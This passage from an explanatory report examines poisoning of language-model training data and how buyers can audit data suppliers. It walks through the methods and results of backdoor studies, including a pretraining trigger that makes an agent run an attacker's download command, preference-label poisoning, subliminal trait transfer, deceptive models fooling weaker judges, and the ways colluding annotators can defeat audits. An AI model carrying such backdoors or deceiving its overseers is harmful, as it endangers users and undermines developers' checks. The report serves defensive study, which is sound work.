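Poison that changes a model during pretraining may not affect the product that customers use. Souly and colleagues kept training some of their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The German backdoor slowly weakened. Its rate of decline depended on how the poison had been arranged, but they found no clear rule for this. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

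The researchers also tried training directly against the backdoor. Because German answers stood in for harmful ones, they taught the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia similar training cut it almost to zero. This test favours the defence, because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, whereas a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would correct it only by luck.

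The earlier results from Zhang, Rando and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. Their gibberish backdoor survived post-training, even when poison was only 0.001% of the data, and so did one that made a model repeat the private instructions it had received. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests did not survive. Ordinary safety training opposes that backdoor because it teaches a model to refuse such requests, but it is unlikely to cover gibberish after a strange string. The models may also have been too weak to learn the harmful-request backdoor properly, since they often produced broken text instead of a harmful answer after the trigger.

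Their fourth attack used no trigger. It made models favour one product over another, or state a false claim as fact, for every user who asked. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the paper that contains the HalfLife estimate. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included short exchanges, written like public comments, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probability each model gave to a sentence praising the favoured brand with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would give the first sentence the higher probability about half the time.

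When the exchanges made up 0.1% of the tokens, all the models shifted by about 20 percentage points. The researchers then gave the models instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of good answers, using no poisoned data. The table gives the shift in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Weights | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
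| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. These poisoned examples had labels marking who was speaking, which a filter could easily catch. Without those labels, the two largest models kept essentially none of the effect.

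This result and the finding that large models are as easy to poison as small ones mostly concern different stages of training, which may be why they seem to conflict. Souly and colleagues measured their 72 models during pretraining, and the brand experiment agrees with them at that stage. Its 65-million-weight model with 0.01% poison and its 709-million-weight model with 0.001% were each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. The shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the share of poison was ten times lower in the larger model. Some other pairs of results match less well, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this question.

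The drop in larger models came only with instruction tuning. The effect of tuning may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Questions about cars or vaccines resemble the ordinary questions in instruction data, so tuning on that data could plausibly affect how a model answers them. A rare trigger would hardly ever appear in the data, so tuning may have less effect on how the model responds to it.

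The evidence that larger models lose planted preferences is inconclusive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, using different post-training data from Graf and colleagues, found that such preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights. Graf and colleagues also tested each brand pair on only 20 held-out examples, so a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance. A shift in which sentence a model assigns a higher probability also may not change what it recommends to a customer.

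### From gibberish to harmful commands

Souly and colleagues left open whether a few hundred documents could teach a model something more dangerous than gibberish, and whether the result would survive a complete training pipeline. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions, though with much more poison. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

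All the later training was clean, starting with example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets a reward for solving them. The backdoor survived all three stages. The largest model gave the harmful command on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The agent almost never gave the command without a trigger, and it did as well as a clean model on ordinary tasks.

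These percentages need some care. The researchers let the agent try each request 32 times and counted a success if it gave the harmful command at least once. If each try has the same chance p of producing the command, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)³²

and a p of only 8% is enough to reach 92.7%. The true average could be higher, since some requests may trigger the command more reliably than others. Counting this way makes sense for an attacker who has thousands of chances and needs one, but it doesn't mean that the agent obeys the trigger nine times in ten.

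The folder path is the more worrying trigger because a user at the targeted company would supply it during normal work, so the attacker doesn't have to. The trigger also worked with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. In a smaller fine-tuning study, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) used a whole dialect as the trigger. When about 1% of the examples paired African American Vernacular English with toxic replies, the model became markedly more toxic towards people who wrote in it.

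Hu and colleagues' results depended heavily on the form of the poison. Some of their documents imitated conversations in which an agent gave the harmful command. Others only stated, in ordinary technical prose, that the command belonged with the trigger. With the folder path as the trigger, the prose version reached 92.7% and the imitated conversations only 3.2%. The researchers think later training easily replaces a habit of replying in a certain way but does not change what the model has learned as a fact. If so, a filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective poison.

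Larger models were more vulnerable here, the opposite of what happened with brand preferences after instruction tuning. With the folder path, the success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same text, so only their size differed. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

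The attack was far weaker with a realistic number of documents. At 0.1%, the poison was roughly 500,000 short documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, the rare string triggered the harmful command on 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 longer documents that had reliably made models produce gibberish. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and the researchers didn't try smaller amounts of poison with the folder path, which had worked much better.

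Other training pipelines may remove more of a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time, but training the model on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated it. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. The two experiments differ in the stage at which the backdoor was planted and in other ways, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different results.

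Hu and colleagues expect models with far more than 4 billion weights to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. Their agents learned only to repeat one fixed command. They leave open whether pretraining data could as durably teach a coding model to write a different hidden flaw into each program it works on, which would be much harder to catch.

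## What can go wrong when data is bought from suppliers?

Developers use much of the data they buy for post-training. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments showed that fewer than a hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor at that stage. A developer knows who its contractor is, but has probably never heard of most of the people the contractor depends on.

### From the laboratory to the contractor's tools

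AI laboratories increasingly buy the judgement of people with professional training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), the data company Scale AI gradually recruited better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, and OpenAI came to rely more on newer suppliers such as Mercor. Mercor finds doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to help train models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as Mercor clients, so competing laboratories have shared a supplier.

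El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, on one of Mercor's projects. After her day job, she uses fictional cases to write tasks for a model. For example, the model might have to write a pupil's developmental history from interviews, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third fills in background information. Kozak's team has 40 contractors, and she thinks the project has hundreds. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human* reports that Mercor's contractors often don't know whose model they are training.

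The laboratory has a contract with the data company and can ask about its methods. It may also be able to watch some of the work. Mercor (2026) said in a public statement that many of its customers have the experts work on the customer's own platform. Even then, the laboratory can't see whether a contractor is copying from a chatbot on a second screen. It knows least about the software the data company runs, much of which comes from volunteers and small firms that have no contract with the laboratory.

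### The Mercor breach

LiteLLM is a free software library for connecting applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The Next Web puts the library's downloads at 97 million a month. At that average rate, people would download it about 90,000 times in 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions.

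LiteLLM's developers believe the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their own code. Someone had compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to a timeline from the security firm Datadog in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The attackers then seem to have used stolen credentials to upload the malicious versions straight to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's public source code, so customers couldn't have found the attack by reading it. Customers whose systems installed only a particular older version were safe.

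The malicious versions collected passwords and access keys from any machine that installed them and sent these to the attackers. Mercor was one of the victims. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy.

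Much of what the press reported about the stolen data comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have taken up to four terabytes. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the group published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web attributes the four-terabyte figure to Mercor, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) attributes it to Lapsus$ and notes that Mercor had not validated it.

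Mercor finished its investigation in June and concluded that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and had a very limited effect on customers' information. A class action lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. Forty thousand is less than 1% of five million, so both could be accurate.

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, a spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Meta has since ended the relationship, according to a later trade report, Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data but kept its projects running. In early April, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had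 not commented publicly and that Google was understood to be assessing the breach.

Mercor claimed in its June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. The breach doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor was discussing a $20 billion valuation, twice its valuation the previous October.

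The only reported harm is leaked data. Besides personal information, the laboratories feared the exposure of their criteria for selecting data and their instructions for labelling it. Neither Mercor nor the press has reported any altered training records, but Mercor hasn't said publicly whether investigators checked for changes, although it did share separate findings with each customer.

A stolen database password often lets an intruder change records as well as read them, and six days would be long enough to alter a few dozen answers. A customer could rule this out for files delivered before 24 March by comparing them with hashes it recorded on delivery, but it would have no clean version of later files to compare. Customers whose contractors worked on the customers' own platforms were probably safer, since an intruder in Mercor's systems wouldn't automatically have access to those records.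 The leak could also help a future attacker, because anyone with the labelling instructions knows what a reviewer expects an acceptable record to look like.

### Answers written by a chatbot

Data can be wrong even when no intruder has tampered with it. The most ordinary problem is that an annotator who is paid to write an answer pastes in a chatbot's instead. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They logged the workers' keystrokes to see who pasted text, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate rests on only a few dozen summaries, and chatbots of the time already did this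 task well.

A larger team that included the same three researchers studied workers on another platform, Prolific, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023). About 30% used a language model when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut the share by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of research participants admitted, when asked, to using a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. Others presumably used one but didn't admit it.

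These figures come from crowd workers doing short tasks for small sums, so they may not apply to a vet hired under her own name at a professional rate. She has more to lose if someone catches her using a chatbot, but also more to gain, because it can reduce an hour's paid work to a few minutes.

The 2023 Prolific study shows why a buyer may not notice contractors using a language model. Summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use one, the summaries kept fewer of the essential keywords. A buyer who scores each answer separately for quality could therefore favour the contractors who cheat.

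The similarity does harm of its own, because it makes mistakes repeat. Suppose the veterinary company asks three vets the same question and keeps the majority answer. If each vet is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%. If all three paste the same answer from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the company has paid three times for one opinion. Unanimous agreement would also make the wrong answers look especially reliable.

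### Labels that are wrong on purpose

Preference data gives a hostile annotator an easy way to do harm, because the annotator only has to pick the wrong answer from a pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, developers don't train the chatbot on these choices directly. They first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. For a pair of answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually

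P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then writes answers, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If annotators often choose the harmful answer when a question contains a certain word, the reward model learns to score harmful answers highly whenever that word appears.

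In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested an attack by a hypothetical annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to them, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The attacker wants a chatbot trained on this data to comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

When the researchers poisoned just 0.5% of the preference data, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer in a pair fell from 75% to 44% on requests with the trigger, below the 50% expected from guessing. The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. In models with up to 13 billion weights, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive in the final model.

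The gap makes sense because the annotator controls the scores but not what the chatbot writes. A chatbot that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces a harmful answer for the reward model to score highly, so it gets few chances to learn the backdoor.

The attack would take more people in a larger project. If 40 contractors label equal numbers of pairs, each supplies 2.5% of the data. One hostile contractor could then poison far more of the data than was needed to corrupt the reward model, and two working together could poison 5%. With 400 contractors, reaching 5% would take 20 people. In Kozak's project, separate teams write the tasks and review the answers, so a hostile reviewer couldn't add a trigger to the questions without help from someone on the task-writing team.

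Other attacks on preference data need less poisoned data. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added poisoned pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset and got models to mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably, without a trigger. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data was enough, but only when the attacker calculated which pairs would have the most influence and corrupted those. An ordinary annotator labels whatever pairs arrive and couldn't select them this way, but someone inside the data company, or an intruder with access to its files, might be able to.

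These rates are shares of particular datasets, but the number of bad labels may matter more than their share, as in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. A larger order of preference data therefore isn't necessarily safer.

### Traits passed on through harmless data

A purchased dataset could change a model in ways the buyer doesn't want even if every record in it is correct. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found this in *Subliminal Learning*, which studies how training on the output of one model, the teacher, affects another, the student.

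Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls didn't have this effect.

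More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure computer code, which is known to make some models give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained a student on numbers the teacher produced, after removing those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. The original model gave none, and students trained on numbers from a normal teacher did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers also used language models to search the data for the hidden traits, but the models did not detect them reliably.

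The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, didn't pass its preferences to Qwen2.5, an open model from a different company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, apparently because both began training from the same initial weights.

A short calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change d, so its weights are θ₀ + d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how the output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJd. How far this agrees with the teacher's change is

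d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student's step never moves it against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, so the proof helps explain the experiments but doesn't fully cover them.

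Undisclosed chatbot use could therefore harm the veterinary company's model, as well as causing the company to be overcharged. The company started from a public pretrained model, and its contractor's staff might use a chatbot built from the same model. If that chatbot has an odd preference or a planted behaviour, even correct answers about limping dogs could pass some of it on to the company's model. The risk is much lower if the chatbot comes from an unrelated model, but the company doesn't know which chatbot the staff used, or whether they used one at all.

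Later studies reached different conclusions about how robust the effect is. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) modified the technique for more realistic data and reported an attack that worked across different models. The attack succeeded even after another model had paraphrased every example, and it could plant behaviour that appears only after a password. Paraphrasing therefore isn't a dependable defence against someone who designs the data to survive it.

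*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) used calculation to select subsets of pairs from existing preference datasets. Models trained on a subset picked up a particular preference, took on a persona, or answered in a language that didn't appear in the data, and the same subset worked on models with different designs. A supplier could do this with honestly annotated data, just by choosing which records to deliver. A valid signature on every record wouldn't reveal it, because the supplier wouldn't have altered any of them.

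## How can a buyer judge whether a data collector is trustworthy?

The veterinary company can't watch its contractor's staff, so it has to judge them mainly by the records they deliver. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing annotators, gives two reasons this is hard for preference data. People can legitimately prefer different answers, so there is often no correct label to check against. The finished model's performance doesn't help much either, because it is known only late and reflects the work of all the annotators together.

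### Random audits

The simplest check is for a trusted expert to reread a random sample, as in the earlier example of the company's vet. With k checks of N records, of which b are bad, the chance of missing every bad one is about

(1 − b/N)ᵏ ≈ exp(−kb/N)

as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad record needs to check about 3N/b. For 250 bad records in a million, that is about 12,000 checks. At two minutes each, they would take one person ten working weeks.

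If the auditor recognises only a share r of the bad records she draws, her chance of missing them all is about exp(−rkb/N), so she needs 24,000 checks if she recognises half of them. If the bad records carry a backdoor, r could be close to zero.

Frequent cheating is much easier to catch than rare cheating. Suppose the contractor has 40 people who each wrote 500 of the 20,000 answers, and the company's vet rereads five answers from each person, 200 in all. If someone pasted half of their answers from a chatbot, there is a 97% chance that the vet rereads at least one of them. If someone altered only 20 answers, the chance is about 19%.

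The company should choose the sample at random after delivery, because a contractor who knows which records the vet will read can take care over only those. Audits can then deter cheating even when they cover little of the work. If pasting an answer saves a contractor $10 and the vet checks 2% of answers, pasting one pays only if getting caught would cost less than $500. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't mind losing the contract.

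### Hidden test questions

A buyer can also check annotators' work by mixing in golden questions, whose answers the buyer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that golden questions for preference data need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work. If two answers are about equally good, an annotator's choice doesn't show whether the annotator read them. Annotators who can spot the golden questions can take care over those alone.

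Liu and colleagues find candidates with a reward model, which predicts the probability P that people would prefer the first answer in each pair. The buyer keeps the pairs where P is furthest from one half, and human experts can then remove bad candidates. On most of six public datasets, the model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth.

The researchers tested golden questions on 90 annotators and compared them with a standard survey check, a question that tells the reader which option to pick. With both kinds, annotators who got every test question right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with golden questions, so they were better at separating careful annotators from careless ones.

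Adding golden questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If the company pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on n golden questions, an annotator who knows the rule can respond to a more precise test by doing just enough to pass. This keeps them near the pass mark, where luck still matters. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. If the annotator's effort were fixed above the pass mark, the variance would shrink exponentially as n grew. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, and warn that annotators can attack a system that has too few.

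A company with few golden questions has to reuse them, and if the contractor's staff compare notes, they can pick out the questions that everyone received. If the company chooses its questions with a reward model, the pairs that model finds easiest are probably easy for a chatbot too. An annotator who pastes a chatbot's choices might then pass with full marks. Because the company's questions won't contain the trigger, a hostile annotator can answer them all correctly and mislabel only the pairs that contain it.

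### Agreement between annotators

A buyer who doesn't know the right answers can ask several people the same question and check how often they agree. A majority vote treats everyone as equally reliable, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing any true answers. They were studying errors in patient records, where the truth is often unavailable.

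Their model gives each annotator a table of probabilities, one for each label the annotator might report and each answer that might be true. It assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, annotators make their mistakes independently. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess the answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each annotator reports each label. This gives a first estimate of their table.
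3. Use the tables to work out the probability of each possible answer to each question, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using the probabilities instead of the guesses, until the results stop changing.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each label drug doses as safe or unsafe, and half of the doses are safe. Anna is right 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Carl 60%. If Anna calls a dose safe and the other two call it unsafe, the probability that Anna is right is

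(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.108 / 0.150 = 0.72

Anna's vote therefore outweighs Ben's and Carl's combined. The vote of an annotator with accuracy a has weight ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.20 for Anna, 0.85 for Ben and 0.41 for Carl. A simple majority vote would be right 83% of the time, less often than Anna alone.

The procedure can work out these accuracies because they affect how often each pair agrees. Two annotators with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Anna and Ben therefore agree on 66% of doses, Anna and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 54%. Only two sets of accuracies fit all three rates. One is the true set, and the other is 10%, 30% and 40%, which would mean that all three vets are usually wrong. The first round starts from the majority vote and gives estimates of 85%, 81% and 73%. With enough records, later rounds move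 these gradually towards 90%, 70% and 60%.

Collusion breaks the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose Ben and Carl both copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. They now agree with each other on every dose, and each agrees with Anna on 66%. The accuracies that fit these rates under the model are 100% for Ben and Carl and 66% for Anna. The procedure therefore picks the chatbot's answer whenever Anna disagrees with it, even though she is the best vet.

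Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested how well such methods catch cheaters. In datasets labelled by people, they replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who submitted GPT-4's answers, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random honest worker above a random cheater, so ranking workers at random would score 0.5. The Dawid-Skene procedure did well when few cheaters used GPT-4 and got much worse as more did. On preference data it averaged 0.68, and in the worst tenth of the simulated crowds it scored 0.41 or less.

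Attackers who plan their answers can do more damage. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) tested attacks on two methods for combining many workers' numerical estimates. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the attack could make the combined estimates badly wrong. One of the paper's defences uses a median to combine the estimates, which limits how far a few extreme values can pull the result. Another removes workers whose answers have a suspicious influence on the result before combining the rest.

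### Comparison with records the buyer trusts

A group that colludes can agree on false records, so it helps to compare its work with something the group didn't produce. One option is a trusted reference set, a small set of records that the developer has checked and uses to judge the rest. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) uses one to decide how much each data source should count in training.

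They measure how far a source differs from the reference set by looking for a model that does well on one and badly on the other. For source i, the distance, which they call the discrepancy, is

dᵢ = max over models h of |loss of h on source i − loss of h on the reference set|

For yes-or-no labels, the researchers can estimate how much the two sets disagree with ordinary training. They flip every label in one set, merge the sets and train a classifier on the merged data. If the classifier fits that data well, it predicts the original labels correctly in one set and incorrectly in the other, so the original sets must disagree.

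Suppose source i supplies mᵢ records and has weight αᵢ in training, and the weights add up to 1. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of trained model ≤ loss of best model + 2Σαᵢdᵢ + 4ΣαᵢRᵢ + 6M√(ln(4/δ)/2) √(Σαᵢ²/mᵢ)

Both losses are expected losses on the task the developer cares about. The distance dᵢ is the true distance, which the developer can only estimate. M is the largest possible loss on one record, and Rᵢ measures how easily models of the chosen type can fit random noise in source i. The term with dᵢ is small if most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The last term is small if the weights are proportional to the sources' sizes, which means using as much data as possible.

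These two aims conflict, so the procedure looks for a compromise. It treats Rᵢ as roughly the same for every source and chooses the weights that minimise

Σαᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σαᵢ²/mᵢ)

It then trains the model with those weights. The setting λ controls how much a source's size matters, and the developer picks the value that works best on the reference set.

For example, suppose two suppliers have 1,000 records each, at distances of 0.05 and 0.25 from the reference set. The closer supplier gets all of the weight when λ = 5, 75% when λ = 10, and 52% when λ = 100.

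The researchers first tried this on Amazon reviews of 957 products, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For each product, they used 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of each of the other products as the outside sources. The method misclassified 28.9% of test reviews, compared with 30.1% for training on the reference set alone and 31.2% for training on all the data combined.

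In the second experiment, they split photographs of animals into a reference set and 59 sources of 500 images each, then corrupted some or all of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. They tested each kind of corruption on 85 tasks, such as recognising whether an animal is black, which made 510 comparisons. With 50 sources corrupted, the method was clearly better than merging all the data in 468 comparisons and never clearly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as training on the reference set alone, which is the best result that could be expected without a clean outside source.

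The method's advantage over merging almost disappeared when each bad source altered only some of its records. When bad sources altered 20% of their images, the method clearly beat merging in at most 2 of the 510 comparisons, however many sources were bad. This may be because such scattered damage did little harm. But an attacker who chooses records carefully can do a lot of harm by altering far fewer than 20% of them, and the distance measure will miss this. If a collector alters b of its m records, the average loss of any model on that source changes by at most Mb/m, so the measured distance can't change by more than that. For 20 altered answers in 20,000, the change is at most a tenth of a percentage point of error.

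The measure also can't distinguish dishonest data from honest data that differs from the reference set. In another test with the Amazon reviews, Konstantinov and Lampert trained a model to classify book reviews and reduced the influence of reviews of USB drives and other products. This was useful, but nobody had tampered with those reviews. If the veterinary company's reference set covered only cats and dogs, honest records from a parrot specialist could get a low weight. A collector with a copy of the reference set could make its bad data resemble the set and get a high weight.

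Buyers without a reference set can still benefit from knowing who supplied each record. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proved that learning can succeed even if some sources are entirely hostile, as long as fewer than half are hostile and each source supplies enough records. If the learner merges the sources first, no training method can give the same guarantee. The company should therefore ask its contractor to label each record with the person who wrote it, and keep those labels.

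### Paying for honest answers

A payment rule can encourage honest work even if the buyer never learns the right answers. Researchers call this peer prediction, because it scores each person's answers by how well they predict other people's. Simply paying two annotators whenever they agree doesn't work, because both can call every dose safe and earn the maximum without reading anything. Neither can earn more by switching alone to honest work or any other strategy, so this is an equilibrium. It is uninformative because the buyer learns nothing from the answers.

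A better rule is to pay collectors when their answers to the same question match and deduct money when their answers to different questions match. Two vets who call every dose safe agree as often about different doses as about the same one, so they earn nothing.

The table shows the average score per question for two vets, again assuming half of the doses are safe. An honest vet is right 90% of the time, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time and calls half of the doses safe. The scores in the last column include a correction explained below.

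| What the two vets do | Agree on same question | Agree on different questions | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Both always answer "safe" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both paste from the same chatbot | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The uninformative equilibrium still exists under this rule. If one vet calls everything safe, the other earns nothing whatever she does, so she has no reason to make an effort. But each vet would earn more if both were honest, so they have no reason to agree to call everything safe.

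Pasting from the same chatbot is a bigger problem, because vets who do it are paid more than honest ones. Zhang and colleagues have the buyer ask a chatbot the same questions, then compare agreement only among questions to which that chatbot gave the same answer. Among doses that the chatbot called safe, vets who copied it always answer "safe", so they agree as often on different questions as on the same one. Honest vets still agree more often on the same question, because they respond to facts about the dose that the chatbot got wrong. The table's last column shows the result.

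In the tests with simulated GPT-4 cheaters, this rule scored 0.85 on preference data, while the best of the other methods scored 0.70. On three datasets of offensive comments, it beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02. Some real workers also scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder questions or were also cheating, so a low score alone is not a good reason to dismiss anyone. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises the concern that paying for effort can unfairly penalise people who have little time or don't know the task well.

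The correction worked best when the buyer used the same model as the cheaters, but a buyer may not know which model they used. It also depends on people knowing something the chatbot doesn't. If the chatbot in the table were right 98% of the time, two honest vets would score only about 0.03, hardly more than the copiers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 and older or smaller models. Current models are much stronger, so the correction may now work on fewer kinds of question.

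A vet can also do honest work and then deliberately combine it with a chatbot's answers, for example by calling a dose unsafe if either she or the chatbot rates it unsafe. Zhang and colleagues show that such mixtures can earn more than honest answers alone. They reasonably consider this strategy unrealistic for someone who wants to save effort, but an attacker isn't trying to save effort.

### Language models as auditors

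Since experts are expensive, a buyer might ask a language model to judge the answers instead. This can fail badly when the judge is much weaker than whatever wrote the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that language models did worse than random guessing when they judged answers from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The experiments tested models and not human annotators, but a company could have the same problem if it used a cheap model to screen answers that its contractor's staff had pasted from a better one.

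They got better results by using the weak model for peer prediction. The weak model doesn't decide whether an answer is true. It estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

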